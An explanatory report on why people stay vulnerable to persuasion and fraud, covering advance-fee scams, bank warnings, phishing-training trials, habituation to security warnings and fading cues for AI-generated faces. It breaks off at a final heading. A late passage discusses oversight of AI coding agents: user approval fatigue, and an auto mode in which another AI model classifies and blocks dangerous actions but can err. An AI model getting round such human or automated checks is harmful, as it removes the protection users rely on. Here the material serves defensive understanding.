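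The effect extends to arguments. *The impact of repetition-induced familiarity on agreement with weak and strong arguments* reports three studies in which participants saw persuasive arguments once or twice. When they gave the content little thought, repetition made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive. A manipulator who lacks a good argument can therefore exploit this effect with little effort by repeating a bad one.

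Whether people believe a repeated message or object to it seems to depend largely on how much they care. In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) tried to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Cacioppo and Petty had found that moderate repetition helped people consider a message. But in another experiment that Claypool and colleagues describe, participants encountered a message opposing controls on acid rain up to five times, and those familiar with it examined it less closely.

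Claypool and colleagues measured how closely people were thinking by comparing the effects of strong and weak arguments. Careful readers should find strong arguments much more convincing, while inattentive readers may hardly notice the difference. Repetition widened the gap between strong and weak arguments when the subject mattered to participants personally, and narrowed it when the subject didn't. Repeating a weak argument should therefore work better on people who are barely paying attention, as much of the advertising audience is, than on people with a personal stake in the subject.

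These experiments used only a few repetitions, so they don't show whether the extra belief survives hundreds of showings. Wearout studies can't settle this, because most of them measure liking, recall or clicks, and a person can be tired of a slogan and still believe it. The findings on age show how far clicks can diverge from purchases. Older Yahoo users lost interest in clicking on repeated campaigns much faster than younger ones. Yet when Lewis analysed a randomised experiment with 1.6 million customers of an American retailer, online advertising had raised purchases by 20 per cent among those aged 65 and over. This group made up 5 per cent of the customers but accounted for 40 per cent of the total effect. The comparison is loose because the campaigns and the years were different.

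## Consumer fraud and public warnings

Some frauds last for generations even though most people learn to recognise them. In the Spanish Prisoner fraud, already common in the nineteenth century, a stranger writes that a rich man is in a Spanish jail and will share his hidden fortune with anyone who pays to free him. If the recipient pays, more letters follow, each describing a new obstacle that requires more money. The email version usually replaces the prisoner with an official or a widow in Nigeria who needs help moving millions abroad. Both are advance-fee frauds, in which victims pay up front for a larger reward that doesn't exist.

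UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives 24,080 advance-fee cases for Britain in 2025, 38 per cent more than in 2024, with losses of £58.4 million. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, thinks deposits on non-existent cars and holiday rentals drove the increase. People who recognise the "Nigerian widow" version of advance-fee fraud may still pay such a deposit. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports another 16,481 cases in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

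### Why an obvious lie can pay

Scammers also still use the old story about money from Nigeria. On a website that collects scam emails, 51 per cent of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why fraudsters keep mentioning a country that so many readers now associate with fraud.

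His answer depends on the cost of replies. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but fraudsters have to correspond at length with everyone who answers. People who answer and then back out take up time and pay nothing. In Herley's model, the expected profit is:

profit = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

Here N is the number of people who get the email, and d is the share of them who would eventually pay. The fraudster corresponds with a share t of these potential victims and a share f of the other recipients. G is the net gain from a victim, and C is the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays. A more plausible email raises both t and f.

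The table uses the response rates from Herley's example, in which G is nine times C, and adds invented sums of money. Each victim yields £90, each wasted correspondence costs £10, and 100,000 people get the email.

| Would eventually pay | Email | Victims | Wasted correspondences | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Plausible | 8,180 | 16,380 | £572,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Plausible | 818 | 18,018 | −£107,000 |
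| 1 in 100 | Outlandish | 340 | 1,287 | £18,000 |

Suppose the public learns about the fraud, so that only one person in 100 would pay instead of one in ten. The plausible email now loses money because so many people reply and then decide not to pay. The outlandish email misses most of the remaining victims but still makes a profit, because nearly everyone who has learned about the fraud ignores it, which helps the fraudster find the people who haven't.

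Public learning therefore changes whom fraudsters target, but in this example it also cuts profit by 97 per cent. To earn the original sum, the fraudster would have to email about 32 times as many people, which is cheap. Herley argues that some frauds stop being worth attempting when potential victims are rare enough.

Herley also suggests wasting more of fraudsters' time, a defence that doesn't require potential victims to learn anything. Hobbyists known as scam-baiters already answer these emails to keep the senders busy. Such decoys make real victims harder to find, and in one of his calculations, a tenfold fall in the density of victims reduces the number of people defrauded by a factor of 3,500.

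Herley's argument is theoretical, and he has no data on who replies or what fraudsters earn. Some fraudsters might mention Nigeria simply because they copy other people's emails.

### Warnings sent in advance

In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking site to warn customers over 40 that criminals were phoning people and pretending to be from the bank, the police or the tax authorities. The bank told customers to hang up if a caller asked for the code to NemID, the Danish system for logging in to banks and public services.

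In *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024) used the warning's age limit of 40 to test its effect. They collected data on 247 customers who had suffered fraud in the six months before or after the warning and on 1,200 who apparently had not. They compared the change in fraud among customers over 40 with the change among younger customers, and also compared customers just above and just below the age limit. None of their models showed a significant effect. In the raw data, the proportion of fraud victims rose more among the over-40s than among younger customers after the warning.

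The warning was relevant to most of the frauds, since 149 of the 247 cases involved criminals obtaining login details by telephone. But with so few cases, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Some customers may not have read the message, and others may have become more likely to report fraud, which would have hidden part of any reduction. The study is good evidence against a large effect from this one message, but it provides little evidence about repeated campaigns.

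One of the bank's fraud experts pointed out that such messages are awkward because the bank is telling people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank. Customers who trust the bank enough to follow its advice may also trust a fraudster who uses its name.

More personal warnings have worked better in trials that Jensen and colleagues review. In 2003 the AARP Foundation, part of an American organisation for older people, used lists of targets that the FBI had seized from telephone fraudsters. Volunteers reached 119 people on these lists and either warned them about telemarketing fraud or asked them about television. Within five days, another caller made them a fraudulent sales pitch. The warning significantly reduced the number who fell for it.

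In 2014 Scheibe and colleagues tested warnings on 895 past victims of fraud. Some heard a warning about the type of fraud the researchers would later imitate, some heard about a different type, and a control group talked about television. When the researchers tried the imitation fraud two or four weeks later, people who had heard either warning were less likely to fall for it. Those who had heard the matching warning were more likely to refuse outright, but the effect of that warning seemed to fade over time, while the effect of the other did not.

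The second warning's success is evidence of cross-protection. The duration of its effect is unexpected, because in the inoculation experiments the more specific lesson lasted longer. The difference might be because the fraud trial used past victims, or because the warning came from a person they had spoken to.

A trial by Burke and colleagues in 2022 came closer to inoculation. They showed some members of an American internet panel a short video or text about investment fraud, then offered everyone three investments, two of which had signs of fraud. People who had received the lesson showed less interest in those two. The effect faded but was still present after six months among people who got a reminder at three months.

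All three trials measured responses to frauds that the researchers had invented, but a real fraudster can keep calling or change the story when someone objects. The trials also gave each person a call or a lesson, whereas public campaigns often rely on posters and messages that people may never notice. A month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand distributed 282,000 flyers and increased awareness and reporting of fraud, but its evaluation provided little evidence on whether fewer people lost money.

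### Warnings at the moment of payment

Banks can also warn customers just before they send money, when a reminder might be most useful. But fraudsters prepare their victims for these warnings. *The Psychology of Scams*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on interviews in 2022 with 20 people who had sent money to fraudsters. Which? found that the fraudsters created a sense of urgency and coached victims on getting past their banks' warnings.

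Many of the victims had also been tired or upset. Susan, 64, got a message from someone who claimed to be her daughter and to need £2,240 for an overdue loan. Susan was caring for her father, who had just left hospital, while her sister and partner were arguing at home. She wondered what the money was for but decided she couldn't deal with the question just then. She realised it was a fraud only when the sender asked for another £3,100.

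A fraudster took over the number of Lyla's sister and used it to send Lyla, 41, an investment offer. Lyla had doubts, but the website seemed genuine and the fraudster sent screenshots of her sister's supposed profits. She meant to ring her sister, but she was working 12-hour shifts and kept forgetting. She lost £3,000 and didn't discover the fraud until she saw her sister several weeks later.

These interviews show how warnings fail but not how often, because Which? spoke only to people who had lost money. The organisation was also campaigning for banks to refund victims. Still, knowing about fraud would probably not have been enough to protect Susan or Lyla, who needed time to stop and check in a way the fraudster didn't control.

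British banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. A mismatch can expose a criminal who has sent false bank details for a solicitor or builder. The check doesn't help when the person the customer means to pay is dishonest. UK Finance says people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead whatever the warning.

Someone who intervenes in person may do better. Under a British scheme, bank staff can call the police if they think a customer is being defrauded. In April 2025 two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters came into a branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers were waiting outside in their van, and the police arrested them. UK Finance estimates that the scheme saved customers £58.8 million that year. But branch staff now see few of the payments made in this kind of fraud. Mobile banking's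 share of the losses rose from 23 per cent in 2020 to 52 per cent in 2025.

### Displacement or growth?

If people learn to recognise one fraud, criminals may switch to another. This can be roughly tested with British figures on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money.

The most promising sign of public learning is the decline in fraud by criminals pretending to be the police or the victim's bank. Cases fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, halving about every 21 months. Losses fell more slowly, from £137.3 million to £55.5 million, because the average loss roughly doubled to about £9,200. These figures count only successful frauds, so the halving time doesn't measure how quickly people who heard the story became harder to deceive.

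UK Finance thinks the decline is probably due to advertising campaigns and warnings during payment. It does not test this, and banks also improved their checks over the same years. US experience suggests that familiarity alone does not eliminate this fraud. The FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency, reports that losses to impostors of all kinds nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, to $3.5 billion. Many of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert, often one that claimed to be from a bank. These figures come from victims' reports rather than from banks, so they are not directly comparable with the British ones.

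UK Finance divides authorised push payment (APP) fraud into two groups. In redirection fraud, victims mean to pay someone legitimate but send the money to a criminal, for example because a caller pretended to be from their bank. In payee fraud, victims pay the person they intended to pay, but that person is a dishonest seller, investment adviser or romantic partner.

| Year | Redirection losses (£m) | Payee losses (£m) | Total (£m) |
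|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220 | 201 | 421 |
| 2021 | 284 | 299 | 583 |
| 2022 | 241 | 245 | 485 |
| 2023 | 198 | 262 | 460 |
| 2024 | 160 | 324 | 484 |
| 2025 | 139 | 437 | 576 |

The apparent extent of displacement depends on the starting year. Between 2020 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £81 million while payee losses rose by £237 million, so one-for-one displacement could explain only about a third of the rise. Between 2021 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £145 million and payee losses rose by £138 million, which looks like almost pure displacement.

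The yearly figures fit displacement less well. Both kinds of loss fell in 2022. In 2025, payee losses rose by £113 million, while redirection losses fell by only £21 million. Displacement is still possible, because criminals who switch could earn more from the new fraud, but much of the recent increase looks like growth. Some of the increase may also come from older frauds, because victims of investment and romance fraud can take years to realise what has happened and report it.

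Controls on payments may have moved some fraud as well. Since October 2024 a British rule has required banks to refund most victims of APP fraud, but only for payments between accounts in the UK. Losses through international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. Criminals might prefer payments that banks have less reason to block. But international losses had already nearly doubled in 2024, when the rule applied for less than three months. The main domestic payment system accounted for £77 million of the £92 million increase in total APP losses in 2025, so international payments were a small part of the growth.

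An independent evaluation nevertheless found that the refund policy and related measures reduced fraud losses in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). UK Finance's figures cover more kinds of payment, including payments abroad and those above the rule's £85,000 limit. Losses could also have risen less than they would have without the policy.

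Refunds might in principle weaken the lesson people learn from being defrauded. The bank TSB, which has promised refunds since 2019, told Which? that it had seen no evidence of customers becoming careless, although it was judging its own scheme.

Criminals have also adapted to the one-time passcodes that banks send customers to confirm card payments, by persuading customers to reveal them. Cases of criminals using stolen card details for remote purchases reached a record of nearly 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss was £132, down from £300 in 2016, a fall that UK Finance attributes partly to the codes. Banks then campaigned against sharing passcodes, and cases fell by 19 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. In the same period, cases of criminals breaking into people's online, mobile or telephone banking rose by 38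 per cent. The campaigns may have worked, and some criminals may have switched to breaking into bank accounts, but the timing alone doesn't establish either.

Some technical controls have lasted much longer. Losses to counterfeit cards in Britain fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes the decline to chips, which make cards harder to copy and don't require customers to recognise a fake.

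### Why losses can rise while people grow warier

The FTC told Congress that reported fraud losses in the United States reached $15.9 billion in 2025, up from over $12 billion a year earlier. Investment fraud accounted for $7.9 billion. Losses depend on how often criminals attempt fraud and how much they take each time, as well as on how easily people are deceived, so these totals don't show that Americans have become more gullible.

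British figures give some idea of how much each of these matters. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud-detection software, recorded 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by only 7 per cent. If both figures covered the same frauds, the success rate per attempt fell by about a third. Losses still rose by 19 per cent because criminals made many more attempts and took about 11 per cent more per case. These estimates are only illustrative, because the figures don't cover exactly the same frauds and better detection software could have found more attempts. Banks may also have stopped some payments that customers were willing to make.

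Fraudsters can make a good income even if most people resist them. The Payment Systems Regulator (2025) found that over a third of British adults said criminals had targeted them with authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which would be about 18 million people. Banks confirmed 248,070 cases in 2025, or roughly one for every 70 people targeted. Many victims don't report their losses, so the true success rate is higher.

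New people also keep replacing those who have learned. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of the population consists of newcomers who have never heard of a fraud, such as people opening their first bank account. If half of the people who don't know about it learn each year, the share who remain unprotected settles at about:

unprotected share = n / (n + e)

Here n is the yearly rate at which people become unprotected and e is the rate at which unprotected people learn. If n is 2 per cent and e is 50 per cent, about 4 per cent of British adults, or over 2 million people, are unprotected. If another 10 per cent of those who know about the fraud forget each year, n rises to 12 per cent and the unprotected share to about 19 per cent. These rates are invented, but the share stays above zero as long as newcomers arrive and memories fade.

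People who have banked for decades can be newcomers too, when they start to use a mobile app or look for investments on social media. Others, like Susan, become vulnerable for a day or a week because they are preoccupied.

When victims stay silent, other people learn about scams more slowly, because the victims' friends never hear what happened. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), law-enforcement agencies believe that only 2 to 6.7 per cent of victims report their losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that the FTC, allowing for underreporting, estimated that the true cost to Americans in 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion. Low reporting also makes trends hard to read. If the share of losses that victims report rose from 5 to 6 per cent, the official total would rise by a fifth without any additional fraud.

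Fraudsters usually get faster feedback than their victims. They know within hours or days whether a story has produced a payment, while an investor may believe in a fake fund for years. A fraudster who tries several stories can therefore drop the weak ones long before the people who fell for the others have learned anything. However, Herley points out that fraudsters learn who will pay only by trial and error, so when victims are very rare, they may run out of money before finding enough of them to learn from.

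### What artificial intelligence could change

Banks and fraud-prevention companies agree that criminals now use AI, but they have published much less about how far it has increased losses. Ruth Ray of UK Finance says in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* that AI helps criminals write more sophisticated messages and quickly build websites that look legitimate. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-prevention technology, say criminals open bank accounts with fake identities and deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). UK Finance divides its figures by type of scam and method of payment, not by whether criminals used AI, so they can't be used to test these claims.

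According to LBC, a Barclays survey found that 78 per cent of British adults think AI has made scams more convincing, and that only one in three feels able to identify an AI-generated scam.

Herley's model suggests that software able to conduct the correspondence might matter more than better writing, because a reply from someone who never pays would then cost almost nothing. Suppose that cost falls from £10 in the earlier example to 10p, while each victim still yields £90 and one person in 100 would pay. The plausible email would then make about £72,000, and the outlandish one about £30,000. Fraudsters would no longer gain by putting off wary people, and the absurd stories that many people have learned to recognise could become rarer.

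### The cost to honest firms

People who have learned to avoid fraud may also avoid honest sellers they don't know. *The ripples of scams*, by Strange, Leader and Niblett, reports a survey of 8,359 British adults carried out for Which? in August and September 2025. Among people who had experienced a scam in the past year, or whose close friends or relatives had, 73 per cent gave safety as their main reason for shopping with well-known companies, compared with 59 per cent of everyone else.

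Over five days, the researchers also questioned 29 people with experience of scams. Some had stopped buying from unfamiliar websites, and one no longer used the sellers that Google suggested, although these had often been much cheaper than the large retailers. A new business that depends on being discovered this way loses customers because of frauds it had nothing to do with. In the terms used earlier, these shoppers have changed their response bias, and avoiding an honest new seller is a false alarm.

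The survey doesn't prove that scams caused the difference. People with experience of scams were younger and more likely to get their news from Facebook, and they may have shopped differently even before that experience. Strange and colleagues call for more research on whether behaviour changes. Of the people with experience of scams, 55 per cent relied on customer review sites, compared with 46 per cent of others. These sites may help them find honest small firms, but fraudsters can also write reviews.

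## Phishing training and security warnings

Workplaces offer clearer evidence of learning than fraud totals, which rise and fall for too many reasons to show how much the public has learned. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that seems to come from a colleague, a company or another trusted sender, usually to get a password or install harmful software. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations to see who falls for them. The employer knows which messages are fake, records what each person does, and can repeat the test on the same people for months and choose at random who gets training. Staff generally know that such tests happen but not when, so they respond as they would on an ordinary working day.

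The usual method is called embedded training. An employee who clicks the link in a simulated phishing email, or types a password into the fake site behind it, sees a page that explains the mistake. Unlike many fraud victims, the employee finds out within seconds. Such quick feedback is good for learning from a mistake, except that the employee suffers little more than some embarrassment.

### Two large field trials

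For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them, also chosen at random, saw an optional training page if they fell for an email. The page pointed out the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes. The researchers counted "dangerous actions", such as submitting login details or enabling macros in an attached document.

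The half of the employees assigned to training did worse than the other half. They performed dangerous actions on roughly 4.6 per cent of the emails (2,730 actions), compared with roughly 3.7 per cent (2,155 actions) for the others. Of those assigned to training, 801 clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 of the others.

A survey after the experiment suggests one reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Some may have thought that a security system had caught a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

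Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a similar trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of nearly 4,000 and sent them eight monthly tests in 2023. One group saw only an error page after clicking the link in a test email. The others saw a page of general advice, the same advice adapted to the email, a general question-and-answer exercise, or an adapted version of that exercise. Clicking the link counted as failure, even if the person would not have gone on to enter a password.

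Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. No type of training was consistently the best, and the choice of email affected the failure rate far more than training did. The table compares the control group with a simple average of the four training groups for some of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training groups |
|---|---|---|
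| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to the dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Simple average of all ten | 13.8% | 12.0% |

On these averages, an attacker who emailed 1,000 untrained employees would get 138 clicks, and training would cut that to 120. That reduction does little to protect an employer if a single stolen password is enough to let the attacker in. An attacker who tried all ten emails and kept the most successful would raise the click rate by about 17 percentage points, ten times as much as training lowered it.

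Many employees who avoided the first phishing email fell for a later one. In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once. Hundreds avoided seven emails and then fell for the eighth. The organisation's compulsory annual security course did not seem to help. Employees who had finished it within the past month fell for the emails about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

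The 1.7-point figure may understate the effect of embedded training on people who receive it, because it covers everyone in the training groups, including those who had never clicked and so had never seen a lesson. If about a third of the people in those groups had seen a lesson by the time of a typical test, the figure would mean a gain of about 5 points for that third. However, few of the people who saw a lesson studied it. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them.

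### Why other studies find that training works

Many earlier studies were more encouraging. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists a 2008 study of 311 people in which embedded training improved performance a week later, and a 2009 study of 515 people who still remembered what they had learned after two weeks.

In research that Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their original level within four or five months, and one study found that the benefit disappeared after a month. Laboratory volunteers also pay more attention to the lesson than employees do. Volunteers in one study spent 15 minutes on it, while the median session at UC San Diego Health lasted no more than 10 seconds for any type of training. People taking a quiz are also told to look for phishing, whereas at work they are trying to get through their email.

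Some workplace studies reported that failure rates fell over time but had no untrained group for comparison, so the fall may not be due to training. At the click rates in the table, an employer that sent the vacation notice first and the password reset last would see clicks fall from about 31 to 2 per cent even if nobody had learned anything.

Whether training appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial by the Zurich researchers, who sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Among people who fell for at least one email early enough to have a chance to improve, 7.9 per cent of the control group submitted login details all three times, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who got embedded training. Training had no significant effect on clicks. The difference in submissions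 rests on few people, about ten in the control group and one in the training group.

Another group got no lesson, only an email warning of consequences after each failure. In this group, 1.5 per cent submitted details all three times, which was not significantly different from the rate with training. They also clicked less often than people sent to the training page. When the researchers interviewed 25 employees, nearly all who had seen the page said they had not gone through its content. One closed it on realising that the email was a test.

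Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little. The warning email also contained a threat, so fear of the consequences may have contributed to the effect. If training does work as a reminder, that would help explain why the two Zurich trials disagree. The next test came within weeks in the second trial, but the emails in the first were about two months apart on average, which gave people more time to stop being careful.

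Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no evidence that compulsory training reduced clicks on phishing emails among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Nearly all of the employees had to watch training videos, and half of those also practised on sample emails. Everyone then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Of the trained employees, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the untrained, a difference well within chance. Employees clicked on 15.0 per cent of the emails rated hard to detect and 7.0 per cent of those rated easy.

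That study's title claims more than its data support. Company rules limited the untrained group to 462 people, so the estimated difference has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a benefit as small as the one found at UC San Diego Health. Trained employees also seemed to do better than untrained ones on the hardest emails and worse on the easiest, but this pattern is based on even smaller groups of untrained people.

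### Whether a lesson carries over to the next email

Protection against phishing is of limited use if it covers only the email someone has just seen. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined whether it extends to other emails, using records of 19,341 university employees who each received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page.

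People clicked on an email 20 per cent of the time if they had clicked on the previous one, and 9 per cent of the time if they had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as how busy their jobs are. After adjusting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

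They also coded each email for five persuasive cues: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the university's affairs. In the model that gave the 7.1-point estimate, the increase was 4.1 points when the next email shared none of the previous one's cues and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. A useful lesson should have helped people most with emails that resembled the one they had just got wrong.

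The estimated increase almost disappeared when a training page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and also urged people to report such messages. Pages that marked the email's suspicious features did slightly worse than pages that did not. These results suggest that employees may gain more from noticing their own reaction and having a specific action to take than from a list of clues.

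The university did not assign any of this at random. Everyone who clicked was sent to a page, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the page from that of having clicked. People may also have lasting weaknesses for particular cues, which would make them fall for similar emails regardless of the page's content. There were only 17 emails, so each design appeared in few combinations.

AI could make it easier to write phishing emails that suit the recipient's job. In a survey described in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people judged AI-written phishing messages containing four increasing amounts of workplace information. They knew that the messages were simulations, so their answers can't show how many would have clicked at work. AI-written messages can also fail to convince, since a wrong detail about someone's workplace can expose the deception. But the wide range of click rates at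 UC San Diego Health suggests that attackers could get many more clicks by finding the right pretext, even from trained staff.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Warnings worked much better than training in the first Zurich trial. A third of the participants saw a short warning above the simulated emails, another third saw a detailed one that listed the suspicious features, and the rest saw none. People who saw no warning performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 among those who saw the short warning and 893 among those who saw the detailed one. The difference between the two warnings was not significant.

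A warning appears when people need it, so they don't have to remember a lesson. But the company showed these warnings only on simulated phishing, so none were false alarms, and each person received at most eight in 15 months. Ordinary email filters also flag legitimate messages. Employees who keep seeing warnings on harmless email have good reason to stop reading them, and Lain and colleagues call for tests under those conditions.

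Habituation, which dulls people's response to banners and slogans, also dulls their response to signals meant to protect them. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to decline with later showings. The decline was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance changed each time.

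Lower activity in these areas doesn't prove that people ignored the warning, since recognising something familiar may take less effort. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer and also measured their behaviour. In the first of two experiments, they recorded brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention recovered at least partly between days, as habituation theory predicts, but still declined over the week.

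In the second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions that some apps requested. They heeded the warnings less and less. Those whose warnings varied in appearance also became less careful, but much more slowly, and still heeded most warnings at the end. Three weeks is a short time, though, and people might eventually habituate to all the varying designs, as web users did to banners.

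Some protective habits persist despite repetition. Employees in the first Zurich trial could report suspicious emails by pressing a button, and they did so at a steady rate for 15 months. They reported more when the company confirmed that they had been right. Such feedback gives employees some sign that reporting was worthwhile, which they don't get from heeding a warning that usually proves unnecessary. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, so a few alert people could help a company block an attack before most of their colleagues had opened the email. Still, 32 per cent of the participants clicked on at least one simulation during the trial.

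### Routine requests for approval

Many safeguards rely on people to approve or refuse requests, such as an app's request to use a phone's camera or a website's request to store data. If nearly every request is harmless, people have little reason to examine the next one.

Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and reading a request properly takes 10 seconds. A person who reads every request spends about 83 minutes for each harmful one they catch. A person who approves everything makes the right decision 99.8 per cent of the time, saves that time and may never learn of the mistake. Even people who understand the risk can therefore get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. This differs from a lack of persuasion knowledge.

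A familiar appearance can be enough to trigger the habit. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and design of a consent request shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users agreed more often when the request resembled the licence agreements people accept when installing software. A manipulator can exploit this by making an unusual request look routine. The most successful phishing emails at UC San Diego Health, about vacation and the dress code, also resembled ordinary office notices.

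AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands on a user's computer, are a new source of such requests. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval by default before many of these actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 93 per cent of the requests and warns that constant prompting leads people to stop paying close attention.

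The approval rate alone can't show how careful users are. If 93 per cent of the requests deserved approval, a perfect reviewer would have the same rate as someone who refused 7 per cent at random. To measure how well users spot harmful requests, researchers would need to mix requests they know to be harmful with ordinary ones, as employers mix simulated phishing with real email.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and started watching for trouble instead. That could be a sensible use of limited attention when mistakes are visible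 and easy to undo, but it offers less protection when a single command can delete files or send private data to a stranger. The comparison can't show that experience changed users' behaviour, because people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

Anthropic's auto mode shifts part of the job from the user to another AI model, which checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The model does not get bored as people do, but it can make mistakes, and users who rely on it will get less practice in spotting them.

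## AI-generated faces, photographs and video

Advice on spotting AI-made pictures, like phishing training, usually lists flaws to look for. These are the flaws of the image generators in use when the list was written, and developers release new generators several times a year.

### What became of three cues

In June 2018 the computer scientists Yuezun Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Siwei Lyu published *In Ictu Oculi*, a paper on detecting deepfake videos by how seldom the people in them blinked. Face-swapping programs rarely produced closed eyes because they learned from photographs, and few published photographs show people with their eyes shut. News outlets passed the tip on to the public. Within weeks, according to an October *Wired* article, strangers had sent Lyu's team links to deepfakes that blinked more normally. The makers of these videos had apparently corrected the fault on purpose,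 which took little more than adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data.

Malformed hands lasted longer as a cue for spotting AI-made pictures. By late 2022, extra and fused fingers were a standing joke. In March 2023 the image company Midjourney released a version that drew hands much better, and newspapers began to warn that the cue was failing. Bad hands annoy paying customers, so developers had reason to fix them whether or not anyone used them to catch fakes. But the fault didn't vanish at once. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues asked American intelligence analysts to judge pictures from 2024 or earlier. Before any training, 58 per cent of the analysts' comments on suspicious pictures mentioned anatomical faults such as odd fingers.

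Faces made by generative adversarial networks, or GANs, sometimes had mismatched earrings or eyes of different colours. A GAN consists of two programs, one that makes faces and one that tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. In a guide to recognising GAN faces, published in December 2018, the artist and programmer Kyle McDonald explained that the mismatches occurred because GANs struggled to coordinate distant parts of a picture.

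That cue faded gradually over several versions of StyleGAN, the GAN that the chip company Nvidia introduced the same month. Nvidia changed the design in StyleGAN2 to remove a different fault, droplet-like blobs, but earrings seem to have improved mainly because the models did. *Capturing variability in children's faces* reports that StyleGAN2 still produced some misshapen earrings. *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, from the University of Leeds, covers a study of the 2021 version, StyleGAN3, and still lists non-matching earrings among the usual mistakes.

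| Cue | Publicised | When it faded | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little blinking | June 2018 | Within weeks in some videos | Makers corrected it on purpose |
| Malformed hands | 2022 | From March 2023, though some pictures from 2024 still had them | Better models, and pressure from customers |
| Mismatched earrings or eyes | December 2018 | Rarer in later versions of StyleGAN, but still present in 2021's | Better models |

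A telltale flaw can disappear from the generated pictures people see while the generator still produces it, because someone can discard the flawed images first. For the study of children's faces, a researcher generated 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces, picked out those that looked like children and discarded any with irregular features. A fraudster can also filter out flawed faces. If three in ten have a visible flaw, it takes about 143 attempts to get 100 clean ones, and the extra attempts cost almost nothing.

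People may keep trusting a cue after it has disappeared from AI faces. Homeland Security Newswire's *People Are Overconfident About Spotting AI Faces* describes an experiment in which participants were consistently confident that they could spot AI faces, even when their results did not justify it. The researchers attribute this to reliance on cues that used to work and to experience with popular tools whose faces are less realistic than the best available. Some researchers now consider visible flaws too easy to spot to count as a test, and *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* uses badly flawed faces only as attention checks.

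### How well untrained people do

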